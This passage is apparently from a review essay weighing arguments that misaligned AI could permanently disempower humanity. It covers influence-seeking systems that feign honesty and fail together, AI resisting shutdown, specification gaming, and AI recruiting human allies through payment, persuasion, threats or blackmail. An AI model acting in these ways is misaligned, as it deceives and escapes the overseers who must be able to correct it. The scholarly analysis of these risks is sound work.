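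That would be a failure of correction, but it would not make the fifth premise true unless humans later lost the rest. Carlsmith says little about such arrangements, which he finds strange to imagine. He thinks matters would already be quite dire by then, and he doubts the arrangement would last. A system with long-term goals that has already taken power against people's wishes would probably have reasons to take more, and it would have opportunities to do so as long as it remained.

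Carlsmith thinks sharing power with some AI systems might eventually be the right thing to do, since they might have experiences or interests that matter morally, and might have just claims to political rights. But he wants people to make this choice deliberately, understanding what they are doing, and not have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of.

### From a trillion dollars to permanent loss of control

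The fourth premise's threshold of $1 trillion in damage is lower than it may sound. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, roughly a sixth of the threshold. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 16 times the threshold, yet the pandemic did not bring Americans close to permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith says there is "a very big difference" between the damage in the fourth premise and the outcome in the fifth.

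But hurricanes and viruses do not plan. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to stop it and could adapt as they changed their methods. Past disasters are therefore a poor guide to how often people would recover from AI power-seeking. Wars also involve opponents who plan, but so far the winners have always been human.

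Damage is also a poor measure of power. A system might do $1 trillion of damage by causing a financial crash in a clumsy theft, yet gain nothing. It might also gain great influence through lawfully earned property while doing almost no damage. Carlsmith offers the $1 trillion figure only as an example of high-impact power-seeking, and it works better as a sign that control is failing than as a measure of how much control people have lost.

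A disaster of this size would be a worrying sign. Under the earlier premises, people have already found it much harder to build safe systems than dangerous ones that look attractive, have deployed some of the dangerous ones anyway, and have responded to smaller failures without preventing a very large one. This gives less reason to trust the next response, and Carlsmith accordingly writes that "things are looking dire" by this stage. But the disaster would also be harder to ignore than anything before it, and could produce the political will that smaller failures had not.

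His 40% is a judgement about which of these effects would be stronger, and he offers no data or model to settle it. The figure covers both fast and slow takeoffs. He is most doubtful that the damage would grow into disempowerment when takeoff is slow, so a reader sure of a slow takeoff has reason to choose a lower figure, and one sure of a fast takeoff a higher one. Soares's view of the narrow band is another reason to choose a higher figure.

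### When AI power means human powerlessness

Even if AI systems gained a great deal of power, humans would not necessarily lose theirs. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a wide range of things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. If AI systems gain illegitimate power over people, those people are by definition worse off in that respect. But several parties can gain power-to at once. For example, someone who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, while patients gain years of healthy life.

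Carlsmith defines power, roughly, as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. This is power-to, so AI systems could gain a lot of it without disempowering anyone. To support the fifth premise, the argument must explain why the way AI systems gain or use their power would disempower humans.

Bales describes three forms that the loss could take:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over humans.
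- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build good everyday lives, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form social ties.
- Disenfranchisement: humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The disempowerment in Carlsmith's premise is closest to disenfranchisement. People might have enough to eat, and even interesting work, while AI systems made every decision that affected the long-term future.

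Bales thinks AI systems might want power over humans so that they could use human labour and prevent people from shutting them down or building rivals. How far they would go depends partly on their goals. An AI with a short-term task has little use for control of civilisation, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might object to even minor human interference.

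It also depends on how capable the systems are. Systems that are too weak cannot gain power over people, while systems far stronger than humans may have nothing to gain from human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. Bales calls the range between the two the "Goldilocks zone". If capabilities rise gradually, AI systems should pass through it, but he notes that any system strong enough to control humans might already be too strong to need them. A system might also disempower people while it was in the zone and leave them alone afterwards, which would be terrible for those who lived through it but not permanent.

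Like Barnett, Bales thinks that a misaligned system might do better by trading with people than by using force, even in the Goldilocks zone. He thinks disempowerment could still happen, since an AI could use economic pressure and manipulation to control people. But anyone making the argument would then have to explain how trade would lead to such control, which he thinks is more complicated than arguing from force.

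An AI that gains power-to can also harm people without aiming to control them. Land and minerals are limited, so an AI that acquires them may leave less for everyone else. It might also use its power to make the world harder for humans to live in. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he considers the case for expecting such empowerment speculative. He does not say that a single system must hold all that power.

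Bales notes that many systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise humans, although none of them intended to. Carlsmith's wording depends on this possibility, but Bales leaves it mostly unexplored because the interactions among many systems would need a separate paper. His conditions on goals and capabilities therefore challenge the idea of a deliberate takeover by one system more strongly than the idea of disempowerment by many systems together.

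### How much power a misaligned system would want

The fifth premise also depends on how much power AI systems seek. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that supporters of the argument have not shown that AI systems would seek power on the scale it requires. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to conflate. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power. The claim he thinks the argument needs, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that they would pursue it so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

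Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Far fewer people seek control over the whole world, and most would find it unattractive. An AI that would accept humanity's disempowerment must either care very little about that outcome or have other goals that outweigh it.

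One common argument is that developers will make AI systems misaligned by accident. Thorstad accepts that this will happen to some degree. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But some misalignment is too minor to threaten civilisation, as with a system that slightly overvalues green tea. Thorstad finds no evidence that such errors will become large enough to do so, and he thinks more capable systems may understand instructions better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every human tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

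That answer, like good behaviour in testing, is weak evidence of good goals, and Thorstad acknowledges that deception may make misaligned goals hard to detect. But his objection to the original argument still holds, because the possibility of deception does not show that a system has dangerous goals.

Other researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each. They measure the power of a state s by how well the agent could expect to do from there:

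Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, s, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward from s onwards if the agent makes the best possible choices. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, the theorem is that a state that offers all the options of another, and perhaps more, has at least as much power for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

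In a small example, an agent must choose one of four states to stay in forever, one of which is being switched off. Each state has a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the cases, so the agent avoids it in the other three quarters. Turner and his colleagues infer that agents will usually resist shutdown, and conjecture that they will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

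Thorstad replies that an agent could avoid shutdown without trying to take over the world, for example because it wants to help people. He also suggests adding a "Dreamland" to the model, a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If we add 96 such states to the example, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 96% of the shuffles, so by the same reasoning nearly every agent would go there. One could object that an intelligent agent would see all these states as much the same, but then counting options is a poor way to predict what it will do.

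Thorstad's last objection is that developers do not assign goals by shuffling them. He values helping an old woman across the street and would hate to rob her. We could swap those values on paper, but that does not mean he could easily have grown up preferring robbery. Likewise, counting the harmful goals an AI could have does not show how likely training is to produce one.

The words "in aggregate" in Carlsmith's fifth premise mean that no system has to want control of the whole world. Many systems could each want a moderate amount of power, and their gains could add up to nearly all of it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is therefore stronger than the fifth premise requires, at least if it describes what each agent wants individually. But systems with moderate aims may be easier to satisfy or correct, and they may compete with one another, so an argument that relies on them needs another explanation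 of why humans would permanently lose.

The wider evidence was also inconclusive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public examples at the time of misaligned power-seeking. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. Several said observed behaviour was only a small part of their reasons for concern, and that they relied more on conceptual arguments.

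In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the conceptual case. He imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about and asks what it would do if it always chose the option with the best expected result. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful by default, but proves that we cannot always rank the agent's options by how much power they offer. For example, whether a fortune or a seat in government gives an agent more power may depend on what it wants to do. In such cases, we cannot predict what the agent will choose just from knowing that power is generally useful.

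Tarsney thinks the general case for power-seeking is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It is less useful for predicting what one of many systems would do when choosing among modest gains, which is a problem for arguments that don't assume a decisive advantage. To predict that many such systems would together disempower humans, Carlsmith needs more specific evidence about what they want and how they would affect one another.

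## Gradual accumulation of influence by AI systems

Barnett's case against a violent AI takeover does not cover a future in which people hand over control gradually and lawfully. Two accounts describe how that could end in human disempowerment. In one, AI systems seek influence and gain it by doing useful work, until people can no longer take it back. In the other, human influence shrinks because companies, governments and cultures no longer need people, even if no AI system seeks power. Discussions of "gradual" risk often conflate the two accounts, but they rest on different assumptions, and some objections apply to only one.

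### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubted that AI catastrophe would look like one malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described two problems he thought more realistic: AI will be much better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they can't, and training may produce systems that try to expand their own influence.

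Trial and error works well when results are quick and easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well the two kinds of task get done.

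People would give AI systems measurable proxies for what they care about, and the proxies would gradually diverge from the things they stood for. A police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safe might hide its failures and suppress complaints. Companies that aim at profit would increasingly manipulate consumers and capture regulators. Investors would still own shares, but when they tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

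For a while, people would notice such problems and fix them with better measures and new rules. Christiano thinks fixing them would eventually become too complex for human reasoning, so people would have to hand the job of fixing the system to AI as well. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he gives some reasons why people would lose track. AI systems would be very numerous, think very quickly, and have seen far more data about their specialist fields than any human. AI might also take over the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it.

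There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, so well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether life was improving. Some countries might try to slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. In the end, human values would be only one influence on the future, and not a particularly strong one.

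He supports this account with examples rather than data. Its weakest step is the claim that people will lose the ability to correct bad measures, since institutions have always had to deal with misleading statistics and often improve them. For this loss to become permanent, the problems would have to grow faster than people's ability to fix them, even with AI contributing to both.

### Influence-seeking and correlated failure

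The other problem in *What failure looks like* begins in training. Machine-learning methods try enormous numbers of behaviors and keep the ones that score well. Once some of these behaviors rely on a detailed understanding of the world, a system that seeks influence will also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence.

Christiano does not know how often AI systems would come to seek influence. Many different goals would give a system a reason to do so, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But developers usually modify systems that already work, so a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard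 to prevent it. The first argument relies on counting possible goals, so Thorstad's objection to that kind of reasoning applies here too.

AI systems that seek influence would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. To catch the dishonest ones, people need some advantage in knowledge or understanding, which they will lose if AI systems become more sophisticated than humans. They would then need AI systems to do the monitoring, and those systems might seek influence as well.

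At first, influence-seeking systems would earn money for their owners, give sensible advice and try to look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to stop people from shutting it down. People would understand the general danger but not how large it was, and they might put off expensive precautions until they saw a clear warning shot. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one.

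Eventually, society would depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed at once. At that point, many influence-seeking systems would simultaneously have more to gain from a strong position after a collapse than from continued good behaviour. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, which would worsen the disturbance and push other systems into conditions unlike those in their training. Frightened people would also make mistakes. Afterwards, people would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

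The risk of collapse can depend heavily on whether failures are correlated, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a country relies on 100 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and could not recover from losing 20 or more at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of such a loss in a given year is less than one in a billion billion. Suppose instead that all 100 fail together in response to a kind of shock that has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The average is still one failure a year, but the chance of an unrecoverable collapse within 50 years is about 40%. In the other 60% of cases, people would see 50 years without a failure, so they could infer very little from a good record.

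No system in this example could defeat the country alone. The argument assumes that many systems will fail together and that people will be unable to recover, rather than that a single system has a decisive advantage. Christiano gives reasons to expect both but does not estimate how strongly the failures would be linked.

He also describes a version without obvious destruction. As armies, police forces and government departments become more automated, military leaders might one day give an order and find that nothing happens. Their emergency response would rely on similar systems and might fail in the same way. One commenter on the post warned that readers could miss the military implication, that any army worth having would by then be robotic and humans could not defeat it. On that reading, AI systems collectively end up with an overwhelming advantage, although none of them needed one at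 the start.

Gradual accumulation could also produce a single dominant system. Another commenter suggested that AI-run companies might merge, because AI systems would not have the coordination problems that people have. If a country let one AI take over its whole economy, that AI could gain a decisive advantage and turn on everyone else. Christiano replied that this would make the risk worse without changing its broad outline. He also wrote that if takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the classical picture, because the same problems would arise inside one laboratory before people had deployed AI widely.

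### Automated companies and the production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI but no single person or machine is the cause. In his "production web" stories, automated companies trade with one another until, together, they can operate without any input from companies outside the web.

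Competitive pressure drives this accumulation. Critch calls a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" if it is not very sensitive to which agents carry out which parts, as with wars and economies. If one company refuses to automate, a faster rival can take its customers. Persuading one manager to hold back, or fixing one company's AI, therefore does little to stop the process.

In a 2023 paper that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell describe two competitive pressures. Companies automate their own work to operate faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are also faster. Once this web of automated companies is complete, the companies no longer need people to make or buy their products, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. In 2024 Critch gave a personal estimate, not derived from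 a model, of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these.

One objection is that a company could automate everything and still serve its shareholders. It would make the same trades and produce just as efficiently, then use its profits as the shareholders wished. Competition explains why people might stop working in such companies, but not why the owners would lose the benefits.

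The objection is weaker when the people harmed are not the owners. A factory can be run in its shareholders' interests and still poison a river. At present, workers can strike, customers can stop buying and governments can impose fines, but in a production web only governments would still have that kind of power. So whether the web would be catastrophic depends largely on whether governments could still regulate it, and on whose interests they would serve.

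### Hanson's reply to Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* In economics, a principal is someone who pays another person, the agent, for help. An agent who knows things the principal can't observe may earn extra money, which economists call "agency rents". The principal may also get less of what they wanted, which is an "agency failure".

Hanson thinks that losses from agency problems probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. If AI doubled what people could achieve, they might lose twice as much and still be about twice as well off. For Christiano to be right, the losses would have to grow so much faster than the benefits that people ended up catastrophically worse off than before. Hanson knew of nothing in the large academic literature on agency that supported this.

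The literature on principal-agent problems lists many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but greater intelligence is not one of them. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and their models typically predict modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help running a kingdom. He suspects that the child would be better off with more capable advisers. He concludes that people who think AI is different need to explain why.

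Stuart Armstrong took up the example in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. In the discussion below it, he mentioned that advisers have deposed child rulers, an agency failure that he thought economists rarely if ever list. A reader replied that what matters is whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adults do. Equal rates would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom does not make the problem worse. Neither Armstrong nor the reader gave figures.

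Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI?* and concluded that the economic findings do not transfer easily to AI. The models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals, and small changes in assumptions can alter the results. Agency rents also measure only part of what could go wrong, though they may help show how much wealth AI systems could accumulate.

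This is compatible with Hanson's remark that the models already assume perfectly rational agents, because a model that also assumes a perfectly rational principal cannot show what happens when the principal is unable to follow the agent's reasoning. Hidden information and coordination, which are both on Hanson's list, are also central to Christiano's worry about systems that conceal their aims and then fail together. A commenter on Hanson's post cited a 2023 experiment in which agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were acting for in a simple online shopping task. The experiment shows that conflicts between agent and principal occur with AI, but not that the losses outgrow the benefits.

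Hanson's argument is strongest against the slide towards measurable goals, where people can still dismiss an adviser who serves them badly. It is weaker against correlated failure, because people may have no way to dismiss AI systems once the police and the courts depend on similar ones. He also mentions a different concern, which he says is well known. AI systems that are more useful than people might earn and save more, until together they control most of the world's capital. They could do this honestly, without any agency failure.

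### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate. If AI can do these things instead, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them do so. This could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked.

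The economy is the clearest case. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. People can buy coffee because many others grow, transport and serve it, and because they earn money to pay for it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI might do those as well. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster competitors, and people who expected AI to take their jobs would have less reason to train for them, which would speed up the shift to AI.

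Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may become richer but have much less say in what the economy produces. Suppose that people initially receive all income, and that the economy then grows by 20% a year while their income grows by 5%. After 30 years their income has more than quadrupled, but their share of the total has fallen from 100% to less than 2%. In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use.

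The paper applies the same reasoning to culture. Some customs and ideas spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. In the past, a custom that did enough damage to its community tended to disappear when the community failed. If AI systems also create and pass on culture, a harmful idea could survive without a healthy human community. An early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that emerged in 2023. Users shared its conversations and journalists wrote about them, so the persona entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the persona spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a review that criticises other parts of the paper, praises this point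 about culture.

Governments also depend on people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The paper compares AI-powered governments with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. AI could provide most of a government's tax income, do most of its administrative work and replace the soldiers who might disobey. It could also predict protests and stop them before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones.

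People might hope to use one institution to control another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people more dependent on the government while the government became less dependent on them. Companies that profit from automation could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

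Competition makes reform harder. A country that limits AI gives up some economic benefit, so companies have a reason to evade the limits, and countries without limits may pull ahead. The paper therefore argues that such limits would mostly be stopgaps unless countries coordinate. It says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though people can still intervene now.

Without assuming a decisive advantage, Kulveit and colleagues need to show that people's interests will suffer once institutions no longer depend on them, and that competition will defeat efforts to prevent this. The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Governments of rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, seem to pay less attention to people whose taxes they do not need. But Norway was a democracy before it became a large oil producer and has remained one. Most rich countries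 also support people who are too old or ill to work, although many of these people can vote and have working relatives who care about them. No country has yet had to maintain such arrangements when hardly anyone's work was needed.

### Keeping property without working

One economic objection is that people can have money and rights without working. Retired people live on savings, investments and pensions. If humans own land, companies and shares when AI replaces their labour, they could live on the income and trade with AI systems. The law could still protect their property, votes and personal freedom, even if AI systems were collectively much more capable.

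In the example above, people's share of income fell because their income grew more slowly than the economy. If they owned the machines and reinvested the profits, their income could grow just as fast. They would also be less likely to lose ownership if AI systems had no legal right to own property. Companies have a reason to oppose such rights, since AI systems that could demand payment would cost more to use.

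But owners do not always control what they own. A person might legally own a company but rely on AI systems to manage it and report how well it is doing. Christiano's investors, whose advisers deceive them, are in this position. Even without any rights of their own, AI systems could have considerable influence through assets that humans legally own.

Ownership can also lose its value in a changing economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Millidge's (2025) argument in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite their strong initial position. People who own today's assets may similarly fall behind the owners of new ones. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, discusses how property rights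 themselves could also erode.

A commenter on Millidge's post asked why powerful AI systems would tolerate human property rights at all, since they could replace the whole legal system if they disliked the results. This reply requires AI systems strong enough to do so, which brings back much of the assumption that the gradual account was supposed to avoid.

Defenders of the property-rights objection answer that AI systems might want to protect property out of self-interest. If some of them seized human assets, the others would learn that their own assets were not safe. Societies let groups such as the Amish keep property that could be taken from them, and secure property encourages investment and trade. The protection would be weaker if AI systems could agree on rules that protected one another's property but not that of humans.

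Even secure property rights would leave many people with little, because most people own few assets. A small number of owners might control an automated economy while everyone else relied on their goodwill or on government payments. Nearly all humans could then permanently lose their power to these owners. That would be disempowerment, but would not satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise, which requires misaligned AI systems to cause it.

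Constitutional monarchy shows how rights can survive without power. British kings gradually lost control of the government but kept their titles and palaces. One critic of gradual disempowerment pointed out that force played a part. American colonists rebelled against the British king, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, so later monarchs knew what could happen if they refused to give way. By analogy, AI systems might take over some countries violently, and the rest might then surrender peacefully. The critic thought this would be much closer to a traditional AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

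### Accumulated damage and a triggering event

Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk also builds up through many smaller changes, but it ends in collapse. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are almost everywhere. She calls the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its causes: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

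By this time, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

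Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets, and riots follow. After years of reading propaganda, people do not trust one another enough to restore order. Small errors in AI systems become serious as conditions change, and hospitals and communication networks fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the collapse may become irreversible.

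In the paperclip story, an example of a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligent system causes the disruption and can reach almost everything. In the accumulative scenario, many different AI systems each damage part of society, and the damage in one part makes the others worse. This argument requires society to become too fragile to absorb a shock and unable to rebuild afterwards, but it doesn't require any AI system to be able to overpower humanity.

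Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more connected, as people saw when Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it does not show that a worldwide crisis is likely to be permanent.

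The triggering shock in Kasirzadeh's example is supposed to be modest, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The example therefore does not show how much of the collapse is due to the earlier damage. She acknowledges that researchers still need to build dynamic models of these interactions and test them against historical data and controlled experiments.

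The collapse would not necessarily leave AI in charge, because AI systems also need electricity and working networks. That makes it different from Christiano's cascade of failures, after which powerful influence-seeking systems remain. It also differs from the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the economy and government may continue to function without serving people.

### Resistance, conflict and political differences

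Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both leave out much of what societies do when technology threatens them. Their scenarios include feedback that reinforces a trend, such as automation giving companies more money to promote automation, but not feedback that slows or reverses it, such as job losses leading voters to demand restrictions. He thinks this makes society look like a passive victim of technology.

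Jedlička gives examples of resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI, and activists have gone on hunger strike against the development of the most advanced systems. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

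Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect, not just to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail, even if it was sound. Fear of advanced AI could likewise change laws, investment and public behaviour before such AI exists. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which these reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development. A prediction that AI will disempower people might then help prevent that disempowerment.

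His criticism is partly fair. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, riots and wars only make the collapse worse, and when citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. Her diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries, but the overall trend is towards greater fragility. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution but expect AI-powered security forces to make both less effective. They also propose ways to strengthen democracy and limit AI's influence, so they don't assume people will do nothing.

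Christiano, whose account is not one of the two Jedlička examines, expects popular movements to push for reform and some countries to try to slow down. He thinks they will probably fail because the movements will be badly directed and the countries will fall behind. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would work.

The historical examples do not settle that question. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Industrial workers later gained influence through strikes and elections, but their employers still needed their labour. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI would remove this source of power. Resistance would then be most likely to succeed early, while companies and governments still depended on people. If Jedlička is right that people react to expected changes, they might organise in time.

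Jedlička's argument about political differences challenges the claim that disempowerment would be global. He expects countries to take different paths because the European Union has stricter rules on AI and a tradition of protecting workers, China's government tightly controls companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. If even a few large countries kept their people in control, humanity as a whole would not be disempowered.

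Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would punish those countries. How severely would depend on what they gave up. If a cautious country's economy grows by 5% a year and its rival's by 10%, and they begin at the same size, the rival's will be about two and a half times as large after 20 years. That could be a serious military disadvantage, but smaller countries often remain independent beside much larger ones. Showing that competition would defeat reform requires evidence that the gap would become far greater, or that the stronger country would use its advantage to force a change.

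Jedlička says events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He does not claim that gradual disempowerment is impossible. He offers no probabilities and describes his historical comparisons as aids to thinking, not predictions.

He also doubts that conflict over AI would simply set humans against machines. People who work for AI companies or depend on them for income might form a wealthy and influential group that defended AI against those who had lost their jobs or independence. He calls the two sides "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". AI systems could then have powerful human supporters without having to recruit them.

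## AI systems allied with human actors

Anyone who joins an AI system's side strengthens it and weakens its opponents. An AI that could not defeat all of humanity might therefore only need to be strong enough to decide a conflict between two groups of people. But people strong enough to help an AI win may also be strong enough to control it afterwards.

### How much help an AI would need

Suppose that humanity has 100 units of power and that AI systems, acting together, have 30. "Power" here covers everything useful in a conflict, including money, soldiers and computers. If a fraction f of human power joins the AI side, that side is the stronger one when

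30 + 100f > 100(1 − f)

which means that f must exceed 35%. Without allies, the AI systems would have to more than triple their own strength to match humanity.

At the threshold, each side has 65 units. On the AI side, the human allies hold 35 and the AI systems hold 30. If this alliance narrowly won, the strongest party in it would be human. Some people would have defeated others with the help of AI, and the losers might suffer terribly, but humanity would not have lost its power.

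For that to happen, the AI systems must then outgrow their allies. Suppose that after the victory the AI systems' power grows by 20% a year and their allies' by 5%. The AI systems overtake the allies in the second year and have ten times their power after about 18 years. The allies would have many years to notice and object, so this version of the argument needs an explanation of why they would not. Perhaps they would come to rely on AI to run their army and economy, as in the gradual accounts.

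If the AI systems start with A units, they need a share of human power greater than (100 − A)/200.

| Power of the AI systems | Share of human power needed | Power of the human allies at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 45 |
| 30 | 35% | 35 |
| 50 | 25% | 25 |
| 80 | 10% | 10 |

AI systems with more than a third of humanity's power can win with human allies weaker than themselves. If they have less than a third, a narrow victory leaves their allies more powerful than they are.

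People who stay neutral change this result. If 40% of human power stays out of the conflict, the AI systems with 30 units need only 15% of human power to match their opponents, which makes them twice as strong as their allies. But the neutral people keep their 40 units and could intervene later.

The example treats power as a single quantity, but there are different kinds of power. An AI may need one kind of help, such as someone to run a laboratory or keep its computers on, and a few people might provide it.

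### Payment, persuasion, threats and factions

Carlsmith lists several ways a misaligned system could get people to work for it. It could pay them, including people willing to break the law, or promise them wealth, power, health or happiness. It could persuade them with tailored content, lies, or moral and political appeals. It could also threaten or blackmail them. Some of these people might not know they were helping an AI, since it could hide behind a shell company or impersonate a human.

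Hired workers mostly contribute their labour, so in the numerical example a thousand couriers would hardly change f, while a general or a finance minister might change it a good deal. An AI could gain that kind of support by backing a faction. Carlsmith mentions that a system might strengthen or influence political candidates and parties, corporations, dictators and terrorists. It might also lobby against monitoring, or spread confusion and mistrust to make it harder for its opponents to cooperate.

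A faction can accept an AI's help without sharing its goals. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and plan political campaigns, but disposed to seize power if that would get them more food and entertainment. He thinks people would find it increasingly hard not to use them, because candidates who refused would lose elections, and companies and armies that refused would fall behind their rivals. The chimpanzees would gain influence by being useful, without convincing anyone that they should rule.

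Payment, blackmail and promises are all unreliable ways for an AI to get human help. A paid helper may leave for better pay, a blackmailed one has reason to go to the police, and a promise works only if people believe it. An AI also needs people less as more factories, vehicles and weapons become automated, because it can probably control machines more easily than it can control institutions that depend on human workers. An AI therefore benefits most from human help when it is weak, which is also when its helpers have the most bargaining power.

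### People who hand over control willingly

The classical story usually begins with an escape, in which developers try to confine an AI and it gets out. Sotala points out that its creators might instead release it, or even put it in charge of a large company. He gives five reasons why they might do this:

- Economic benefit or competitive pressure, because an AI with more freedom may earn more.
- Criminal or terrorist aims.
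- Ethical or philosophical conviction, for example a belief that the AI deserves its freedom.
- Confidence that the AI has good values, or that it is too weak to do harm.
- Desperation, as when someone close to death hopes that the AI can save them.

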